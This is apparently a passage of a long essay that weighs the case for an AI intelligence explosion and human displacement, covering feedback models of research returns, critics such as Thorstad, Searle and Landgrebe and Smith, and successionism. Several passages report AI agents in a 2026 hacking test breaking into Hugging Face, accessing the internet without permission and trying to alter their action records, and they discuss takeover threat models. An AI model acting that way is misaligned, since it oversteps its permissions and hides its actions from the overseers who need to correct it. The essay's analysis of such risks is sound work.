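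Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for the remaining steps in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built this way would almost certainly have goals other than those its makers intended. They argue that it would take the resources people live on and that people would be unable to stop it.

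| Step | Main support | Argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| People build human-level AI | Brains are physical, and evolution produced them | Argued as a possibility, but any date needs separate evidence |
| That AI builds better AI | Designing AI is intellectual work | Argued |
| Repeated improvement leads to superintelligence | The proportionality thesis | Mostly assumed |
| Its goals differ from ours | Training shapes behaviour and leaves goals uncertain | Argued, but the size of the difference is assumed |
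| It displaces humanity | It needs the same resources and is stronger | Partly argued, on the assumption that its goals have no natural limit |

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened. If every step had a probability of 80%, the chain would have a probability of about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. These figures apply only to this route, since people could also lose control gradually, without an intelligence explosion.

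### The feedback model

Economists have turned the step that Chalmers mostly assumed into something people can measure. Let A be the capability of AI software and R the total amount of research done on it so far, and suppose that

A = Rʳ.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines the exponent r, the return to research, by how much output grows when input doubles. If output also doubles, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2.

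Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling A also doubles the research done each month. For A to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce does this research twice as fast as before, so

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

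| r | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Date at which the model breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 53 years | never |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 75 months | about 110 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | about 41 months | about 43 months |

With r = 0.7, progress slows down even though machines do all the research and never stop improving. With r = 1.2, the doublings get shorter and their lengths add up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 110 months, at which point the model predicts infinite capability.

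No real system would get there. From the thirteenth doubling on, each one would take three months or less, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single large training run can already take three months or more. There is also a limit to how efficient software can become, so *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that r falls as software approaches that limit. An explosion would end, but it could still be enormous. In the example with r = 1.2, AI would be about 4,000 times as capable after twelve doublings, a little under seven years from the start.

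Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and each is very uncertain. Using these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would speed up progress tenfold within about 18 months if there were no other bottlenecks.

Their result depends heavily on the starting speed. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, progress takes more than eight years to become ten times faster. With r = 1.5, the model gives their 18 months only if the first doubling takes about four months. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of progress in algorithms that range from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models (a doubling time of about 21 months) to tenfold a year for all stages of development together (about three and a half months).

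### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in detail against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He first argues that people who predict accelerating growth in machine intelligence through several orders of magnitude need strong evidence, because few quantities have ever grown that way. He then gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

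One objection to this argument is that good ideas get harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors reported that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's productivity had therefore fallen by about 94%.

This evidence weakens the explosion argument less than it seems to. Over those four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. By the feedback model's definition, r was about 5, even though each researcher achieved less and less. Falling productivity prevents an explosion only if it falls faster than the AI workforce grows, which happens when r is below 1. The figure of 5 doesn't apply to AI, because transistor counts don't measure intelligence and chipmakers also spent heavily on equipment. Cunningham and colleagues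 find that AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the people and computing power devoted to research have also roughly tripled. This puts r at about 1, the boundary between progress slowing down and speeding up.

Thorstad also argues that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two procedures whose computing requirements add together. If each uses half the computation and AI makes only one a million times more efficient, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls on whatever AI cannot yet improve.

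The most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is computing power for experiments, which is the objection from Thorstad that has held up best. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on work other than final training runs. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. It might if small experiments reliably predict how large models will behave, but there is too little evidence to tell whether they do.

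His argument from physical limits is weaker. Chips cannot keep shrinking and data centres need a great deal of electricity, which limits how fast AI can grow. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on far less power than a data centre uses, and nothing suggests that brains are close to the maximum.

Finally, Thorstad observes that in many fields exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Modern AI follows the same pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points, regardless of how much computing power a developer starts with. Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how much each point speeds up research. If every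 additional point makes research a fixed percentage faster, a steady rise in the score produces compound growth in research speed.

### AI research by AI

Until 2025 almost nobody could say how much AI contributed to AI research. Companies have since published figures, mostly about their own work. Chan and colleagues report an estimate by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the share of its research and development carried out by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Over roughly the same period, the company has not found a sustained doubling of its overall rate of progress.

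The two findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest went no faster, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). By the same arithmetic, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests 50% as a trigger for governments to reconsider their assumptions about how long they have.

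Other figures show how much researchers use AI. AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power devoted to running coding models in-house grew a hundredfold in six months. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) highlighted an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise came when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest flagship model. These figures are good evidence that researchers find the tools useful, but greater use may not bring a proportional increase in discoveries.

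Results from direct tests of research ability are more mixed. In one study that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. Another system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

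The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. METR based the study on a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The models made only small contributions, while $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4% at the estimated rate.

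*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on AI research to a robot that helps pick apples. It notes that several prominent researchers think such agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. If that continues, each new model will bring a burst of easy improvements and then leave the hard ones to people.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

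Cunningham and colleagues combine the evidence in one condition. Progress in AI will speed up by its own effects, without any growth in human staff or computing power, if

return to research × gain in research per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.

They put the first term at 1 and the third at about 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on Epoch's index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

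Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when any benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. Multiplying the three terms gives about 0.56, so they conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", although the loops seem to be getting stronger. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

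They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over the same 16 points would mean only about 4% per point.

The first term is just as uncertain, and changing it could reverse the conclusion. If the return to research were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that no explosion has begun, and weaker evidence that none is near. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers who made the calculation likewise call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

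Chan and colleagues draw on this work in a September 2026 paper. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that AI has not yet made research productive enough to set off an explosion, but they think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. The paper is good evidence that the idea has entered the field's mainstream. However, it includes few new measurements and almost no direct evidence for two of its four frictions, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes such as training.

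Clark (2026) had gone further in May in *Automating AI Research*, giving a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to build its own successor without human help. He sees unpublished work at Anthropic, but he is also one of its founders. Even if he is right, full automation would not guarantee an acceleration, as the row for r = 0.7 shows.

An acceleration might also stay narrow. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so AI can practise such tasks millions of times, but checking whether a drug is safe or a diplomatic plan is wise takes longer. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up soon in fields with quick checks than in all fields. AI could then rapidly improve its own training methods and still fall short of superintelligence, which by definition covers virtually all fields. However, Cunningham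 and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover a much better way of learning, which would then help in every field.

### El Louadi's critique after a year

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), El Louadi of the University of Tunis set out to test the chain of argument against the evidence, in response to Yudkowsky and Soares and the scenario *AI 2027*. He wrote that sixty years after Good wrote, nobody had observed sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement in any system.

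This is still true. AI now does much of the work in AI research, but people choose the goals, provide the computing power and fix what goes wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction between AI that takes part in research and a sustained process of improvement that needs little human direction. El Louadi's further claim that every major new design of 2023–2025 came from people is also accurate for those years, but it is less useful for predicting the future now that one leading company rates a quarter of its work as led by AI.

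His inference from sixty years of failure was never strong. For most of that time, no machine could do any AI research, so believers and sceptics alike would have predicted no intelligence explosion, and only the last two or three years bear on the question.

He also argues that progress has followed smooth mathematical laws, with no sudden bend upwards. But he calculated the line on his chart from the growth of computing power, using a known formula that links computing power to performance, rather than from observed results. The line would stay smooth even if AI had begun to discover better algorithms rapidly, so it is not evidence against an explosion.

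El Louadi argues that returns are diminishing by comparing annual spending on AI research, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on the MMLU test, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit. The cost of research supports his argument better, because the people and computing power it requires have had to grow about as fast as algorithms have improved. Progress might slow if investors stopped paying for that growth.

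El Louadi thinks that talk of superintelligence mainly serves to distract the public from the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies. Some people may repeat the argument for that reason, but a company's interest in a claim does not make it false. If the claim is true, concentrated power is also part of the danger.

### From superintelligence to displacement

A superintelligence produced by the loop would displace humanity only if its goals conflicted with human survival or control, it pursued them far enough to matter, and it had the means to win.

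Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Energy, materials and computing power help with almost any goal, and people use all three. In the same way, a builder who clears a field for a factory destroys the anthills in it without any interest in ants. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would leave people alone only if its goals gave them some weight, and that few of the goals it might acquire would do so.

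Much of the argument depends on the word "few". A goal picked at random from all possible goals would almost certainly leave people out, but training doesn't pick at random. It starts from a vast amount of human writing and rewards behaviour that people approve of, which makes some goals far more likely than others. Training might still produce a goal that is wrong enough to be fatal, but whether it would depends on how particular methods work, and counting possible goals cannot settle that. The argument also assumes that more resources would always help a system achieve its goal. A system whose only goal was to finish a proof and then stop would have little use for resources beyond those the proof required.

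Events in 2026 show that training does not reliably keep AI within the limits its operators set. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete separately. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents set up a shared message board, accessed the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. This disproves any claim that AI systems cannot act together against their operators' wishes. It is much weaker evidence that they want lasting power, because an agent can break rules to do well on a test without wanting anything beyond the test.

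An AI system that pursues goals has the same reason as people to avoid building a more capable successor, because the successor's goals might differ from its own. That reason goes away if the system can make sure the successor will share its goals, but then the same method might let people give AI systems goals that suit humanity. This weakens the case for an intelligence explosion that produces machines with alien goals, but does not rule it out. A system might build successors because its developers tell it to, or make itself more capable without changing its goals. It might also learn how to pass on its goals only after people have lost the power to use the method.

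Speed would make all these problems harder to correct. If AI improved over decades, people could study each generation before building the next, but in an intelligence explosion they would have weeks to do so, and AI would do most of the checking. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that systems capable of building their successors might increase the risk that people lose control. Chan and colleagues add that a system with harmful goals could build those goals into later models.

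A superintelligence would also need power in the physical world. AI now depends on people to build power stations, make chips and repair machines, much as Butler's machines depended on human attendants. Great intelligence would not remove this dependence quickly, because factories take years to build and many experiments cannot be hurried. Chan and colleagues accept that, for these reasons, even systems far beyond human ability might not speed up technology much. In the meantime, a hostile AI would have to get people to help it by paying, persuading or deceiving them, or wait until robots could replace them. If it killed everyone before then, it would soon lose its electricity and could not succeed humanity.

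## Objections that would dismiss the forecast outright

The arguments from competition and from self-improving machines depend on facts that people can investigate, such as how quickly AI research gets harder and whether machines can run a power station alone. Some critics see no need to investigate them, either because they think a machine is the wrong kind of thing to take humanity's place or because they think the forecast grew out of religion, fiction or commercial interest. If they are right, no amount of progress in AI could make the forecast credible.

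### Searle on machine motives

In 2014, Searle applied his doubts about machine minds to the forecast in a review of *Superintelligence*, the book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the fear of a machine takeover. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle's central claim that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

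The claim rests on a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, copies out the ones the book prescribes, and passes them back. A Chinese reader would take his answers for a fluent speaker's, but he understands none of them. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either. The same goes for wanting: if the man copies out the Chinese for "I want to live", he hasn't expressed a wish, and neither has a computer that prints the sentence. On this view, a computer's only purposes are those of the people who build and use it. It could do great damage as a weapon or a faulty tool, but it could not set out by itself to replace anyone.

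Searle's thought experiment supposes from the start that the answers are perfect, so his argument doesn't imply that a machine will fail at any task. He accepted that nobody need care whether a computer is conscious if it can fly a plane, drive a car or win at chess. He made an exception for malice, which he thought had to be real before anyone should worry about it. But *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, quotes him as finding it easy to imagine robots that a conscious programmer has told to kill every human they recognise. Searle therefore accepted that machines could kill people on a large scale without malice, and disputed only whether they could intend to.

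Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley whose reply MIRI also quotes, locates the danger in the quality of a system's decisions and not in consciousness. A system that pursues an objective skilfully will often push anything the objective omits to an extreme. Suppose that a system divides 100 units of land between factories (x) and farms (y), and that its objective counts only factory output. It gives the farms nothing. If the designers notice and add the farms with a small weight, the system might maximise

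√x + 0.1√y, where x + y = 100.

The best division has y = 0.01x, which leaves the farms about 1 unit. With a weight of 0.5 they get 20. We can work out these figures without knowing whether the system has experiences. The example shows that displacement requires only effective action, though it doesn't show that anyone will build such a system or put it in charge of the land. In a real case from July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A follower of Searle can say that the agents wanted nothing and still accept that the break-in happened.

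The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a better objection about motives, which Shermer (2017) quotes with approval in *Apocalypse A.I.* Pinker thinks people who expect clever machines to seize power are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence, and that a machine might solve any problem without wanting to rule. Unlike Searle's objection, this one concerns what machines will do. If Pinker is right, capable systems won't gather resources or resist shutdown unless somebody tells them to. Russell expects them to do so without being told, because resources and continued operation help with almost any task. Only observing AI systems can settle that dispute, so Pinker's objection is a reason to study them.

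### Landgrebe and Smith on minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) go further than Searle and deny that a computer could ever equal human intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* chose their book after looking for the best book-length technical argument against an AI apocalypse. The second edition keeps the core argument of the first.

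Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible. They say human intelligence is an ability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it operate inside a computer. Smith says that overcoming these barriers would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, 2022).

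Weather forecasting illustrates the difficulty, because small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If an error doubles every two days, a forecaster must measure 2⁵, or 32, times as accurately to see ten days further ahead, and about a billion times as accurately to see sixty days further. A brain is even harder to predict, because it changes its own connections as it works and responds to other brains doing the same, so no foreseeable computer will calculate what a particular person will say next spring.

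A machine would need to speak and reason as well as people do, but it could do so without reproducing any particular person's exact words. Similarly, a weather model that cannot predict whether it will rain on 4 March next year can still simulate realistic weather for March. The argument also depends on the premise that only a model of a brain can do what a brain does. Pocket calculators do arithmetic and chess programs beat grandmasters without containing a model of a brain.

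Landgrebe and Smith can reply that arithmetic and chess have fixed rules, whereas a conversation can draw on anything the speakers know. Their case then depends on what machines can do with language. One of their chapters argues that machines will not master human language, and another that they will not master social interaction. These predictions could prove false. Searle avoided that risk, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had taken it when he named tasks that computers would fail at.

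The first edition appeared in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They learned to do so from vast amounts of text, without anyone writing equations for a speaker's brain. As for social interaction, *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) notes that some ChatGPT personas have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights.

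If "master" has its ordinary meaning, this evidence counts heavily against both predictions. Landgrebe and Smith can still insist that mastery means matching people in every setting, since language models make mistakes that no fluent adult would make. They may be right in that sense, but a machine without full mastery can still take over someone's work or deceive the person supervising it. Their argument would rule out the successor claim only if machines fell so far short of mastery that people remained indispensable.

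The University at Buffalo's announcement contrasts the book with Elon Musk's 2020 statement that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. Musk got the date wrong, but that is very weak evidence that AI will never surpass human intelligence, because people who expected such a machine in 2040 also expected none by 2025. Even a sound proof that computers cannot surpass human intelligence would not rule out other kinds of machine, such as one that works more like a brain than a digital computer.

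### Life and species

Another objection is to the word "species". The New Atlantis' *Will AI Be Alive?* says that leading technologists seek to build what many call a successor species to the human race. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 about what happens when two species both want to dominate the planet, and Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* takes the two to be humans and superintelligence. Zoologists usually define a species as a group of populations whose members breed with one another and not with outsiders. A critic who takes the word literally points out that software doesn't breed, grow or feed, and concludes that it isn't alive, cannot form a species, and so cannot be the next one to rule the Earth.

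The zoologists' definition of a species excludes machines, but it doesn't follow that machines can't rule. The definition also excludes bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, and biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive. The smallpox virus killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, whether or not it counts as alive. Supporters of the successor claim can replace "species" with "population of machines" without weakening the claim.

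A more useful version of the objection is that living things repair themselves and reproduce using materials they find around them, while machines do neither on any scale without people. But the mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a machine can in principle build a copy of itself from parts and a description. The obstacle is therefore an engineering problem, and how long it lasts does not depend on the definition of life.

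### What depends on consciousness

Consciousness matters far more to the value of succession than to its likelihood. The successor claim concerns power, so it would be true even if the machines that took control of the Earth had no experiences. But if humans also died out, there might be nobody left for whom anything could go well or badly. Many people would refuse to call that a succession, because an heir is somebody who receives something. In this stricter sense, unconscious machines would not be humanity's successors. Altman seems to have had a similar distinction in mind in 2016, when he told The New Yorker that humanity's descendants might "extinguish consciousness in the universe forever".

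Anyone who welcomes succession must assume that the machines will have minds of some value, which a forecaster need not assume. Searle's argument fails against the forecast but bears directly on this assumption. If he is right about computer programs, people would be handing the world to machines without minds. If he is wrong, machines could be conscious, and because software is easy to copy, enormous numbers of them could enjoy their lives or suffer.

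No agreed test can determine whether a machine is conscious. A machine's own account of its experiences is poor evidence, because it learned to talk about experience from human writing. Kulveit also notes that companies often instruct their systems to deny being conscious, while in unmoderated settings, personas that claim consciousness can spread because people protect them.

### Prophecy and science fiction

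*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, compares warnings about AI with religious prophecies of a catastrophe followed by a perfect world. Thelot finds the same six stages in both and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as expressions of repressed ancient anxieties.

One way to test that inference is to apply the stages to a warning that proved sound. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

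| Stage | Thelot's version for AI | The ozone warning |
|---|---|---|
| A corrupt present | People have imperfect bodies and limited minds | Industry releases harmful gases |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from mortal bodies | Chemists say the gases will destroy ozone |
| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is in upheaval | Skin cancer becomes more common |
| Threat to survival | Superintelligence with the wrong values could end humanity | Life on land loses its protection |
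| Intervention | Researchers give AI the right values | Governments agree in 1987 to phase out the gases |
| A perfect world | Abundance and endless digital life | The ozone layer recovers |

The last row fits loosely, since a repaired ozone layer is not a paradise. The other rows fit well enough to show that the pattern cannot be used to tell false warnings from true ones. Almost any warning about an avoidable danger will include a fault in the present, a threat and a rescue.

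Thelot also combines the views of people who disagree. The promise of a perfect world comes mostly from optimists such as Kurzweil. Thelot describes the catastrophe in the AI story as inevitable and necessary for paradise, but Yudkowsky and Soares want people not to build the machine. The comparison is still useful for criticizing particular details. A forecaster who promises a final transformation within our lifetimes needs better grounds than hope, because believers have been expecting one within their own lifetimes for about two thousand years.

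Science fiction is a more recent source. In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks argued that it helped motivate the revival of superintelligence in Bostrom's book. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, Hedges interviews a historian who traces the early views of technology leaders partly to science fiction and comic books. Forecasters have also influenced science fiction. Wilks (2019) quotes a 1951 warning by Turing and mentions Good's 1965 paper. Both came before the film *2001*, which features the best-known murderous computer in fiction, and Good advised the film's director.

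A fictional origin is not evidence that an idea is false. The physicist Leo Szilard read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells shortly before he worked out, in 1933, how a chain reaction might release nuclear energy. The novel was not evidence either way about whether a bomb would work. Fiction misleads people more through its plots, which usually need a villain. Readers learn to watch for a hateful robot and may overlook an office that gradually leaves its decisions to software.

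### The record of failed doomsdays

Shermer ends his case with the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. Even taken at face value, this record doesn't justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives (0 + 1) ÷ (200 + 2), or about 0.5%, for the next prediction on the list.

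The obvious reply is that nobody would have survived to record a success. Whether half of all predictions of human extinction came true or only one in a million, the people alive to count past predictions would find that every one had failed, so the count alone cannot distinguish the two cases. However, this reply doesn't make any particular prediction more likely, and anyone predicting extinction from any cause could use it. It also applies only to total extinction. Many people would survive to record a disaster that killed half of humanity, so the absence of such disasters from recorded history is some evidence that they are rare.

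Succession doesn't require extinction, which weakens both Shermer's argument and the reply to it. If people survived as the dependants of machines, as Butler expected, they could record that his forecast had come true. The closest precedents for that outcome are cases in which one group lost control to a more powerful one, not failed prophecies. History contains many such cases, including those of many peoples in the Americas and Australia when Europeans arrived.

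Shermer finds no successful predictions because he counts only those that said the whole world would end, most of which relied on scripture and described no mechanism that anyone could examine. A list of warnings about large disasters would include some that proved correct. Engineers warned before 2005 that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and epidemiologists warned of a pandemic before 2020.

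The same column includes a better argument from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who thought people would notice dangerous behaviour and turn the computers off. His argument holds only if AI systems misbehave openly, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to alter the records of what they had done.

### Successionism and the charge of ideology

The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru trace much of Silicon Valley's thinking about AI to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The acronym starts with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, and ends with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. The label covers both people who want to build superintelligence as soon as possible and people, such as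 Yudkowsky, who want to prevent it from being built, so it cannot explain why someone holds either view.

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel defines successionists as people who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and might become morally better than humans. They conclude that it is wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values, and that humanity should hand over the world even if it dies out as a result. Samuel also reports from an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

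Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, who calls succession to AI inevitable and says that people should not resist it. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* repeats his words from a Wall Street Journal essay, which calls the position a niche one with influential believers. Sutton's argument combines a forecast with a value judgement. Death is inevitable too, but that doesn't make it good or mean that doctors should stop delaying it.

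Kulveit, who was lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. People who build AI have usually heard that it might be catastrophic, but they also want to think well of themselves. They may dread becoming obsolete, and they grew up believing that technology improves life. Successionism removes the discomfort by letting them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. It draws on attitudes and ideas that were already available, including contempt for human cruelty, the image of AI as humanity's children and the idea that progress has a fixed direction.

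Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous. In a brief appendix, he argues that even if some form of succession might one day be desirable, the forms likely to happen by default could still be bad. A reader objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same post about people who fear AI. The objection is fair, because dread may lead one person to successionism and another to deny that machines could ever take over, and knowing what people find comforting cannot establish which of them is right.

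Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, accepts that successionists exist but thinks the term hides a larger group. Successionists want new, autonomous machines to displace people. Others in Silicon Valley want people to merge with machines or upload their minds, which Torres argues would also end the human species. Torres distinguishes a "replacement view", which accepts the end of the species, from a "coexistence view", in which ordinary humans live on beside their enhanced descendants. Torres considers coexistence wholly implausible because the new beings would have no use for ordinary humans and would want their resources.

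Altman, who proposed in 2017 that people merge with AI, belongs with those who want to transform humans. But Torres labels people "pro-extinctionist" because of an outcome that Torres predicts and that they may not want. Torres names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, while admitting that Amodei would probably never say publicly that humanity should die out. The prediction also assumes that powerful beings always remove those they have no use for, but that would depend on their values and on what protection the weaker side had secured.

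None of this supports dismissing the forecast as ideology. If influential people want machines to replace humanity and have the money to pursue it, succession becomes more likely, which is why Torres raises the alarm. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* similarly opposes the AI companies because it takes seriously their attempt to build machines that can replace people.

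### When a motive counts as evidence

El Louadi suspects that talk of superintelligence serves a few companies. Probability theory can show how much to believe a claim when the speaker may benefit from it. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and then hears somebody assert it. The new probability depends on how much more likely the speaker was to assert the claim if it was true than if it was false.

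| Speaker | Chance of asserting it if true | Chance of asserting it if false | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Salesman who profits from the claim | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Insider who loses money by speaking | 30% | 5% | 40% |

The salesman would make the claim whether or not it was true, so his making it is not evidence and the listener stays at 10%. If the listener had mistaken him for an independent expert, learning about his commission should bring the estimate down from 31% to 10%. That drop only removes support the listener was wrong to count, though it can feel like evidence against the claim. To go below 10%, the listener would need a reason to think that the salesman is more likely to make the claim when it is false.

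A forecaster's motive can discredit testimony, but using it to dismiss an argument whose steps anyone can check is a fallacy. Most forecasts contain both testimony and argument. The soundness of Good's reasoning about machines that design machines does not depend on who repeats it. But Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research AI leads depends on internal records and ratings, so the company's interests are relevant to judging it. Those interests may also affect which figures the company publishes, and it can mislead people with accurate numbers by leaving out the unflattering ones.

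Hedges mentions a departing Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That researcher is closer to the insider in the last row, but a dramatic exit can bring attention and new work, so listeners still need to ask what he gained.

AI executives don't always have a commercial interest in making the forecast. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* notes that Altman suggested in 2017 that humanity might merely start up digital intelligence and then fade away, but said in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools and "not entities to replace [people]". By 2026 he ran a company whose customers and regulators were worried about lost jobs. That may explain the change of tone, but it doesn't affect whether his earlier forecast was correct.

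Both sides made charges about motives in November 2026, after the news site Axios reported that some people at Anthropic think humanity will and should hand over some authority to superintelligent systems. *Being Against Handoverism* calls the plan of letting AIs take charge "handoverism". A person can support such a plan as the least bad option without being a successionist. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* notes that Anthropic disputed the report. Rival companies worried privately that talk of ceding control would increase political opposition.

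In CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, Amodei rejects as "absurd" the claim that he wants people to surrender their free will. He distinguishes AI that drives cars or designs drugs from AI that governs. This is close to the distinction between the replacement claim and the successor claim. He also dismisses some of his rivals' talk of human control as "commercial and political positioning".

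He may be right about them, and they may be right about Anthropic. But any chief executive would deny wanting to give up human control, even one who did, so these denials are weak evidence of what the companies intend. The decisions the companies let their systems make are better evidence.

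## Extrapolating from measured trends

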